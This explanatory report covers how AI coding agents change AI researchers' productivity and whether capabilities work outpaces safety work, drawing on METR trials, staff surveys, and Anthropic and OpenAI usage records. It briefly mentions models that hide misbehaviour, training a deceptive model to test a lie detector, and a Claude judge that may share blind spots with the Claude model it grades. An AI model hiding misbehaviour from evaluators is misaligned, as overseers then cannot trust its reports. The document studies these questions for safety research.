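# How AI tools change the productivity of AI researchers, and whether capabilities work gains more than safety work

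## What counts as a productivity gain, and what counts as safety work

AI research involves designing, training and testing artificial intelligence systems. Much of it takes place at a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the rest at universities and nonprofit institutes. Researchers now hand a growing part of this work to AI systems, especially coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps on a person's instruction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that proposes ideas, runs experiments and acts on the results with little human help.

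Researchers use these tools for both capabilities research and safety research. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able, cheaper or faster. Safety research aims to make them behave as intended, or to detect and limit the harm they could do. If the tools speed up capabilities research more than safety research, people will have less of the knowledge needed to control more powerful systems when those systems arrive.

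It is hard to tell whether that is happening, partly because both kinds of researcher use the same tools. An agent that can repair a failed training run can do so whatever the run is for, and OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even with the same tools, safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, for instance when a model hides its misbehaviour. The paper also notes that nobody has good data on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do.

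Anthropic has tried to limit capabilities work through the tool itself. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards on the development of frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage in which Anthropic explains that it was concerned about speeding up AI development as a whole. Anthropic soon revised the first version of the safeguards, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026). Separating capabilities work from safety work with any such filter is hard, because a safety researcher who trains a model to deceive, in order to test a lie detector, needs much the same help with training code as someone trying to get a higher benchmark score.

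### The stages of AI research

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, breaks the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, grouped in six stages: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. (O\*NET is a database that describes about a thousand American occupations task by task.) Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement, and calls these ratings subjective. The stages are useful mainly because AI's contribution varies so much between them.

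*Choosing ideas* means deciding which problem to work on, which results justify more compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models), and when to give up. People still make most of these decisions. When OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by Epoch AI's stages, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it in August 2026.

AI has made more progress on smaller choices within a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had chosen better. The best model's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, these moments were chosen because the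 human had gone wrong. On 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

*Designing experiments* means turning an idea into a test by choosing a comparison, the data and a measure of success. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a project in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem and designed every experiment. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

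AI has gone furthest in writing code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. AI now produces code faster than people can read it, and Anthropic describes human review as a new bottleneck.

*Running experiments.* Large experiments occupy many machines at once, and someone has to watch for failures and step in. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI helps with this. By August, OpenAI saw notable growth in the use of agents to monitor runs and give technical help. Several of its teams used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding them.

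When researchers analyse results, AI systems draw the charts and look for patterns across runs. Anthropic still counts deciding which results to trust among the advantages humans have.

The *communicating* stage covers findings, feedback, status reports and decisions. Epoch AI notes that agents may have other ways to pass results to each other, in which case the summary memo would disappear without anyone having automated it.

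In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model from 2026, Anthropic still judged the model to be well below its own human researchers and engineers.

### Speed, value and progress

AI is far ahead in some stages of research and little used in others, so how much faster it makes the work depends on what is measured. Four quantities need separate names.

| Quantity | The question it answers |
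|---|---|
| Speed gain | How many times longer would the same tasks take without AI? |
| Value gain | How many times more valuable is a person's total output with AI than without it? |
| Researcher uplift | By what factor do AI tools multiply a researcher's effective labour? |
| Progress multiplier | By what factor do AI tools multiply the pace of research progress as a whole, after limits such as compute? |

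Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week spends four hours getting an agent to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken 40 hours by hand. She does the other 36 hours of work unaided. Without AI, that week's tasks would have taken 36 + 40 = 76 hours, so her speed gain is 76/40, or 1.9. But if nobody needed the dashboard, the week produced 36 hours' worth of useful work when it could have produced 40, so her value gain is 36/40, or 0.9.

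Gains in speed and value can differ even when people choose their tasks well. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer keeps the same split of hours, so they still finish four documents but now finish eight pull requests instead of four. With AI, the original tasks would take 6 hours instead of 8, a speed gain of 1.33. The new tasks take 8 hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a speed gain of 1.5. The value gain lies between these, at about 1.41 if value is the square root of documents times pull requests.

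The measures differ more as AI's advantage on one task grows. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the same engineer has a speed gain of 1.67 on the old tasks, a value gain of 2.24, and a speed gain of 3 on the new tasks. Anyone who reports a speed gain therefore has to state which list of tasks it refers to. The ordering of the measures also depends on the assumption that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The dashboard example violates this assumption. METR calls work that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task", and such tasks can make the speed gain on new tasks very high while adding little value.

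Researcher uplift is close to value gain but treats the researcher's labour as an input. A researcher with an uplift of 2 supplies as much effective labour in a week as she would have supplied in two weeks unaided. Research also requires compute, which coding agents do not create, so doubling everyone's labour less than doubles progress. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before coding agents. Assuming that coding took half of a researcher's time and that the new lines are worth as much as the old, he calculates an uplift of about 2.8, and from that a progress multiplier of about 1.8. He gets the multiplier from a production function, a formula for how labour and compute combine, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The figures 8, 2.8 and 1.8 all describe the same tools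 at the same company, and any of them could be misquoted as "the speed-up".

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe the progress multiplier as the number of weeks of work without AI that would match one week with it. They hold compute roughly fixed and count only better algorithms. They forecast that a hypothetical AI system that made coding about a hundred times faster would multiply algorithmic progress by only about five, because teams would still have to wait for experiments to finish and debate what to try next. METR's (2025) forecasting work uses a broader measure that also counts growth in computing power. By that measure, a threefold acceleration means that a year's worth of progress at the 2018–2024 pace takes four months.

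A differential speed-up is a difference between the progress multipliers of capabilities research and safety research. Measuring one requires deciding which work counts as capabilities research and which counts as safety research.

### Where capabilities research ends and safety research begins

Some work is plainly capabilities research. One example is finding a better way to filter training data, which reduces the compute a model needs to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI defines software progress as this kind of reduction. Another example is rewriting training code to run faster, a task Anthropic uses to test each new Claude model.

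Red teaming and anomaly detection are clear cases of safety work. Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find requests that make it produce something harmful. *HarmBench* (2024) is a standard framework for testing automated attacks of this kind and the defences against them. Anomaly detection methods flag inputs unlike anything in a model's training data, so that the system does not act on a confident guess.

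Even safety work such as red-teaming and anomaly detection has some effect on capabilities. *HarmBench* acknowledges that red-teaming tools could make AI systems more reliable and so give companies a stronger reason to deploy them with more autonomy, but it judges the benefit against malicious use to be larger. In anomaly detection, capabilities work also helps safety, because more accurate ordinary image classifiers tend to be better at spotting anomalies.

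*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) contains a longer list of such cases. Pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, makes models both more accurate and more robust. Improving truthfulness, which sounds like a safety goal, also makes models more capable, because being truthful partly means being right. The paper calls these side effects "capabilities externalities" and recommends that researchers who propose a safety method report how much it changes both a safety score and scores for general ability. Anomaly detection does well on this test, since some methods improve it with little change in accuracy.

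The test can detect a method that raises a model's scores, but it misses methods that advance capabilities by making models easier to sell, which brings in money for more research.

### Human feedback and spillover

Reinforcement learning from human feedback counts as both safety work and a productivity gain. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. This was alignment work, meaning work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It addressed goals that a person can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. Making 5,000 comparisons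 took about five hours of human labour, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) presented this as progress on alignment, and the resulting models did follow explicit instructions more reliably. But human raters also preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. The method therefore made it cheaper to run a model that satisfies people equally well, and the definition of capabilities research includes making models cheaper.

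ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with the same method, followed in November 2022 and brought chatbots to a mass market. People dispute how much of its success came from human feedback. The underlying model had improved since GPT-3, OpenAI had trained it specifically for conversation, and anyone could try it in a browser. Training only on well-written example dialogues might have produced something nearly as good. But human feedback was the most visible difference between a text predictor and an assistant, and most of the investment that followed went into capabilities. Its commercial use doesn't settle whether developing it was safety or capabilities research. Several more ambitious alignment proposals also learn from human judgements that are expensive to collect, and nobody could have studied how that method fails without first building it.

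Spillover is progress in one kind of research that also advances the other. Human feedback is the standard example of spillover from safety to capabilities. Pretraining is an example in the opposite direction, since it made models more robust as well as more capable. The definitions used here depend on what the work is meant to do, so the 2017 paper on human feedback counts as safety research regardless of its later effect on sales. This keeps the categories usable, but it doesn't measure spillover. A tool that doubled the pace of safety research would also speed up capabilities research by some unknown amount.

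### What each kind of evidence can show

Benchmarks, including tests in which AI agents do research alone, are repeatable and allow comparison between models, but they favour tasks that are easy to score and may overstate how well the same systems perform in practice. Randomised trials give the cleanest estimate of how AI changes the time a task takes, but they are weaker at measuring value. Developers in METR's own trial reported choosing different kinds of task because they had agents to help, so the time saved might not match the value added (METR, 2026). Company records cover enormous amounts of real work, but counts of lines of code or experiments don't measure the value of that work. Surveys can include direct questions about value, as METR's did in early 2026 alongside separate questions about speed, but the answers depend on people's guesses about how they would have worked without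 AI.

Any of these methods could compare safety researchers with their colleagues. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start by testing AI agents on both safety and capabilities research and by surveying staff, which they consider the most straightforward options. Trials would also work but would take much more effort.

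## Trials and surveys of people who work with AI tools

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. The best evidence is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, when coding tools were much weaker than they are now. The developers in the trial believed that AI had made them faster, but it had made them slower. As of spring 2026, METR knew of no other study that had both measured how AI changed people's working time and asked the same people to estimate the change.

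### METR's early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average and strict standards for accepting changes. The trial was about software development in general, not AI research in particular.

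Each developer listed real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use generative AI on that task. When they could, they were free to use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own hours, and most recorded their screens as they worked.

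The developers fixed the tasks before the coin flip, which matters because counts of output can rise with AI even when nobody has done more work. AI can make code wordier, or lead people to split one pull request into several. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests, and had found 14% to 51% more output with AI. In METR's trial, the developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on the tasks where they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain.

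The clock showed a loss. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and Becker and colleagues calculated the effect as

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

so that a positive number means AI made people slower. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from +2% to +39%. The raw averages differ by even more, 34%. But chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that.

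Before the trial, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After weeks of experience, they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Becker and colleagues also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. These groups were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, since their forecasts of task times correlated with the real times at about 0.6.

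The screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of video by hand, in steps of about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it, and they were idle somewhat more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt faster.

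Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they knew their code so well that AI could add little. The codebases were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years. The evidence for any single explanation is thin because 246 tasks are too few to divide well into subgroups. The researchers also found evidence against some obvious objections, such as that developers had used outdated models or were struggling with an unfamiliar editor.

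Several of these explanations apply less to AI research. A researcher who writes a short script to test an idea often starts from an empty file, with no long-standing conventions to follow and no reviewer who requires documentation. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also expected more reliable systems to help even in the setting they studied. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already often write the core of a solution for the projects in the study without help, though they tended to leave out tests and documentation.

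So the 19% slowdown can't be used to estimate how today's tools affect an AI researcher's productivity. But people may well still misjudge how much AI helps them, since they have to guess how a task would have gone without it.

### The late-2025 trial, and developers who would not work without AI

METR started a larger trial in August 2025. According to METR (2026), 57 developers took part, ten of them from the earlier trial, and they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR used the same method as before, except that it paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

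In the table, a minus sign means tasks took developers less time with AI. The last column converts each change into a speed gain, where a number below 1 means a slowdown.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

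Both late-2025 estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, so neither group's data rule out no effect or a small slowdown. The change among the returning developers looks large, but only ten of the original 16 came back, and they had agreed to do about half of their tasks without AI for a third of the earlier pay. People who benefit a lot from AI would be the least likely to accept those terms.

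By late 2025, many developers had switched to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and didn't want to give them up even for half of their tasks. METR therefore considers the late-2025 figures unreliable and probably too low.

A made-up example shows how this biases the result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to three and a half hours each. On the other four, an agent does most of the work, and she needs only one hour each. With AI, the ten tasks take 25 hours instead of 40, so she spends 37.5% less time and works 1.6 times as fast.

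Suppose a participant has ten tasks, and a coin flip decides whether she may use AI on each task she submits to the trial. Four of the tasks would take her one hour with AI and four hours without it, so she keeps them out of the trial and does them with AI in her own time. METR sees only the other six, where AI helps a little, and measures a 12.5% reduction in completion time, or a speedup of 1.14 times.

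Next, suppose she has a colleague who also has ten four-hour tasks, and an agent cuts each one to an hour. He would lose three hours on each task randomly assigned to be done without AI, so he doesn't enrol. Together, the two developers need 35 hours with AI for work that would take 80 hours by hand, a speed gain of about 2.3. METR still measures a gain of 1.14, because its data don't include him.

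More developers than before declined to join METR's trial because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were withholding some tasks from it. One said they avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If developers abandon the long and tedious tasks, the measured average time without AI is too short, and AI appears to help less than it does.

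Two other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. An agent may work for half an hour while the developer does something else, and it isn't obvious how much of that time to count towards the task. Counting all of it makes AI look slower than counting only the minutes spent on prompts and review. Some developers also said that their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the estimate doesn't compare times for quite the same work.

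METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing from the study, which limits the bias. But the missing developers are the heaviest users of AI, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably more like them than like the volunteers who remained. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

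Every fix METR is considering has a drawback. It could give everyone the same fixed tasks, as laboratory studies do, but would lose the realism of people doing their own work. It could assign whole people, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join, and METR would need many more participants to detect the same effect. Short, intense, well-paid experiments might keep people participating, but they will get more expensive as AI improves, because participants will lose more time on each task they do without it.

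### What technical workers say about their own gains

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". One value question was how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire to replace them. The third was about a fraction of the value of the respondent's work, worded so that the answer should have been roughly the inverse of the number of months.

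The median speed gain was 3, and the median value gain was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. METR had expected the higher speed figure because of Cadillac tasks. It had not expected the questions about months and about the fraction of value to give noticeably different numbers, since both were meant to measure the same thing. METR had also expected people to name more copies than months, because several people can't divide a job without some waste, but that pattern didn't clearly appear. The spread from 1.4 to 2 is therefore at least partly a result of how METR phrased the questions.

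METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 for March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

The survey respondents' remembered gain of 1.3 is for March 2025, which was in the middle of METR's first trial. Developers in that trial believed they were gaining about as much, but measurements showed that they were losing time. The two groups did different work, so the trial doesn't prove that the respondents are wrong about 2025. But the respondents were making the same kind of judgement that the trial developers got wrong, and making it longer after the work was done.

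METR's own employees reported lower value gains than any other group in the survey. METR suggests that because its staff know about the early-2025 trial, they may have corrected their answers towards the truth, or corrected too far. It also suggests that they may do work that AI helps with less, or be less free to shift towards tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff's answers are closer to the truth, which would mean that most of the other respondents are overestimating.

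METR also looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. It reviewed public work by two of them and is confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because they credited agents with things that didn't match its own sense of what agents could do. Another did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in the amount of output than in its value. The remaining two had written too little to judge. This small, informal check covered the answers most likely to be wrong, so it provides little evidence about a typical respondent who reported a gain of 2.

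The sample is another weakness. METR recruited respondents through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its own staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, compared with a far higher share of its staff and their contacts. People with strong views about AI are probably also more likely to finish a long questionnaire about it. Respondents who used AI more or worked at startups tended to report higher gains.

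METR tried to check the answers by asking respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep access to AI tools for a month. The median was 29%, which is loosely consistent with believing the tools are very valuable. But METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit of an employee's extra output goes to the employer, and partly because the answers varied enormously, with some respondents offering more than their estimated pay.

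### Estimates from inside AI companies

Surveys of people at the leading AI companies are smaller, and each defines a gain differently. *Takeoff Forecast* reports a late 2024 survey of four researchers at such companies, who mostly estimated that AI was multiplying algorithmic progress by around 1.1 to 1.2. This multiplier applies to a whole company's progress, so it should be well below the gain that any one researcher feels. The forecasters who ran the survey suspected that some respondents had confused the two.

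In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, respondents said Claude made them 50% more productive and recalled a 20% gain a year earlier. About one in seven reported a gain of more than 100%. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. That work included larger experiments, neglected repairs, and tools that were nice to have but not essential.

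The staff's answers about time varied more. Most said they spent slightly less time on each kind of task and got much more done. Some said they spent far more time, because they had to debug Claude's code or work out what it did. The answers were not anonymous, and about half the respondents had volunteered after seeing a post on the company's internal chat, so enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

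Anthropic offered a reason why its own staff might do better than the developers in METR's trial, who were slower with AI. The conditions that made AI unhelpful in the trial, such as large codebases and unwritten knowledge, resemble those in which Anthropic's engineers say they don't delegate, so the engineers may have learned when not to use AI. This explanation has some merit, but METR's developers could also skip AI whenever they expected it not to help, and in the recordings they still used it on more than four-fifths of the tasks where it was allowed. Anthropic's engineers did have more practice with their tools, whereas fewer than half of METR's developers had used Cursor before.

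A March 2026 poll at Anthropic produced a much larger estimate. The company polled 130 people from across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was then using internally. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic asked about the kinds of project respondents would have been working on anyway, which should exclude some of the low-value extra work that inflates estimates in other surveys.

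Anthropic added that the true gain was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents might not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. It still found the general picture plausible, citing growth in its code output, though that measure is also flawed. In the model's system card, the document of test results published with a release, Anthropic said the answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4. It estimated that the resulting progress multiplier was below 2.

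Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave much lower estimates. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written at the start of April, he guesses that AI tools helped engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as much as working 1.6 times faster would have. His figure at the start of the year was about 1.4. Both figures cover meetings and design decisions as well as writing code.

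Greenblatt's definition explains much of the difference. He asks how much faster you would have to work for you to be just as happy without AI tools as with them. This is close to researcher uplift. He thinks most people answer an easier question, which is how much longer their present work would take without AI. He guesses that it might take anywhere from 3 to 20 times as long. That range measures the speedup on tasks people chose because they have AI, including some they would otherwise lack the skills to do.

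He also lowers his estimate to account for quality. Code written with AI is generally sloppier, and often nobody fully understands how it fits into the larger system. This matters less in AI research than elsewhere, because experiments tend to be small, self-contained projects in which errors are rarely disastrous.

Greenblatt responded to Anthropic's published figure of 4 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He objects that "four times" could mean several things. It could mean that the company would be equally well off without AI if everyone worked four times as fast, or if it had four times as many employees. The second claim is much weaker, because a larger staff is less useful than a faster one. It could also mean only that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. Using the first meaning, Greenblatt guessed that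 the figure for Mythos Preview was about 1.55 for all kinds of work and 1.75 for research engineering.

The choice of meaning greatly affects forecasts. If Greenblatt became convinced that Anthropic's staff were working as if they were four times faster, he would expect AI to take over coding in about 1.3 years instead of four, mainly because it would mean the models were already more advanced than he had thought.

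Greenblatt's numbers are also guesses. He gives no supporting arguments for the April estimates and says he has low confidence in the later ones. He thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in some detail would put the gain closer to 1.5 than to 4. He would rather survey such people than a representative sample, while METR recommends asking managers and people who study productivity. Both proposals would favour informed answers over typical ones, but people who have read a lot about overestimation may overcorrect, a risk that METR's low-scoring staff illustrate.

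One way to test the figure of 4 is to assume that Anthropic's staff misjudge their gains as badly as METR's developers did in early 2025. If output per hour is four times higher, each piece of work takes 25% of the time it would take without AI. METR's developers thought their tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the tasks took 119% as long. Adding the same 39 percentage points to the 25% gives 64%, which is a speed gain of about 1.6. Multiplying the 25% by the same ratio, 119 to 80, gives 37%, which is a speed gain of about 2.7. The trial gives no reason to prefer either correction, and people may judge better, or worse, now that the tools do more of the work. Both corrected figures are still above 1, so Anthropic's staff would have to be much more mistaken than METR's developers were for there to be no gain at all.

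Anthropic's experience also suggests that people overestimate a new model at first. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic looked mainly at positive claims, so it might have missed contributions that people had underrated.

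Anthropic also asked 18 employees whether the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it could, and four others thought it had a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would drop if it discussed the answers with the respondents, because that had happened with the previous model.

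### Safety and capabilities researchers

None of these trials and surveys reports separate gains for safety and capabilities researchers. METR's trials measured open-source developers. Its 2026 survey grouped people by type of job, and the researchers and academics in it may have worked on any topic. Anthropic polled many research teams but published one combined figure. Greenblatt's estimates are for whole companies, covering either engineering or all work.

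The closest comparison by team comes from Anthropic's August 2025 study, which reports what teams used Claude Code for. Building new features made up 54.6% of the pretraining team's use, and much of that was running extra experiments. The alignment and safety team and the post-training team, which refines models after pretraining, had the highest shares of front-end development among the teams, though these were only 7.5% and 7.4%. The alignment and safety team often did this work to make charts and other visual displays of its data. These percentages show how each team divided its use of the tool but don't measure how much it gained, since a team could gain little from running many experiments or save weeks with a few charts.

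METR's employees are the only identifiable group of safety researchers in any of the surveys, since testing AI systems for dangerous abilities is safety work, and they reported the lowest gains. This doesn't show that AI helps safety research less, because METR's staff had special reasons to give low answers, and METR compared them with engineers, academics and founders in general, not with people who build more capable models.

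A company that asked its safety and capabilities teams the same questions would need many respondents. If answers varied as much as they did in Anthropic's poll, and only a few dozen people from each team responded, a safety team that actually gained a fifth less than the capabilities team might easily appear to have gained more.

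## Usage and output records from inside AI companies

AI companies automatically record how their staff use coding agents, including which code they merge, how long the agents run and how much computing power the agents use. Unlike survey answers, these records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they mostly measure activity rather than value. The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic (June 2026) and OpenAI (September and November 2026).

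### Code and coding sessions at Anthropic

Anthropic traced more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026 to Claude, up from the low single digits before it released Claude Code in February 2025. The company considers this figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are in automatically generated files that no person wrote. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. Researchers write a lot of that code, so the production figure excludes some of the work most relevant to researcher productivity.

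Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day, because the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much more work gets done. An engineer could have Claude write 80% of her code and merge no more than before. The daily count was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024.

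The two figures are slightly hard to reconcile. If output per engineer was eight times its 2024 level and Claude wrote 80% of the code, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output. Yet one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Generated files and code that the company failed to trace to Claude probably explain much of the discrepancy. If Claude's share were 90%, the remaining 10% would be only 0.8 times the 2024 output.

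Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more code with AI even though they took longer to finish. Engineers also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic gained a more reliable product but did not save four years of an engineer's time.

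Code quality matters too, and Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift depends on it. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Even if the code is equally good, the extra lines may do less important things. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count.

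Anthropic also tracks how often Claude Code sessions succeed, sorting them into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On open-ended problems, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. In one such problem, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines, and in about two hours it found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two or three days.

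The rule about corrections is strict, but engineers won't correct mistakes they don't notice. The judge may miss these mistakes too, especially since it is a Claude model and could share blind spots with the Claude model it is grading. Anthropic doesn't report how often human graders agree with the judge. The mix of tasks also changes over time. Engineers may have learned which open-ended problems suit Claude, which would raise the success rate, or they may have started giving it harder ones, which would lower it. Changes in the task mix probably don't explain the whole 50-point rise in six months, and Anthropic also found that staff were correcting Claude or taking over from it less often.

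To ease the bottleneck in human code review, Anthropic now uses an automated reviewer, also built on Claude, to check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic reports a similar bottleneck in pursuing ideas, because its staff now come up with far more new projects and tools than the company has the capacity to pursue.

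These bottlenecks help explain why eight times as much code has led to far less than eight times as much progress. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It also said it had become less confident in that judgement.

### Agent use at OpenAI

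OpenAI's records mainly cover how much its staff use agents. The median researcher used them only modestly at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 of inference (the computing needed to run a model) per day. That figure is based on what an outside customer would pay, not on OpenAI's own costs. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build infrastructure.

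OpenAI also adds up the hours that agents run and divides by eight to get "agent-workdays". In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, it used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays. A researcher who runs four agents for six hours uses three agent-workdays, even if the agents spend that time on a mistaken approach. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that agents did three times as much work as people.

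Use has kept growing quickly. OpenAI's November update, *The jagged frontier*, gives spending figures for October, and an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the number of agent-workdays.

| Agent use per researcher per day | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median use, at customer prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
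| Use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 | 5.7 |

By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

Output has grown much less than use. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for a typical research employee had risen 124-fold since December, while the code shipped per active contributor had risen only several-fold compared with the years before 2025. The two figures cover different periods and groups of people, but the gap is too wide for these differences to matter much. Measuring productivity by agent use would greatly overestimate the gain.

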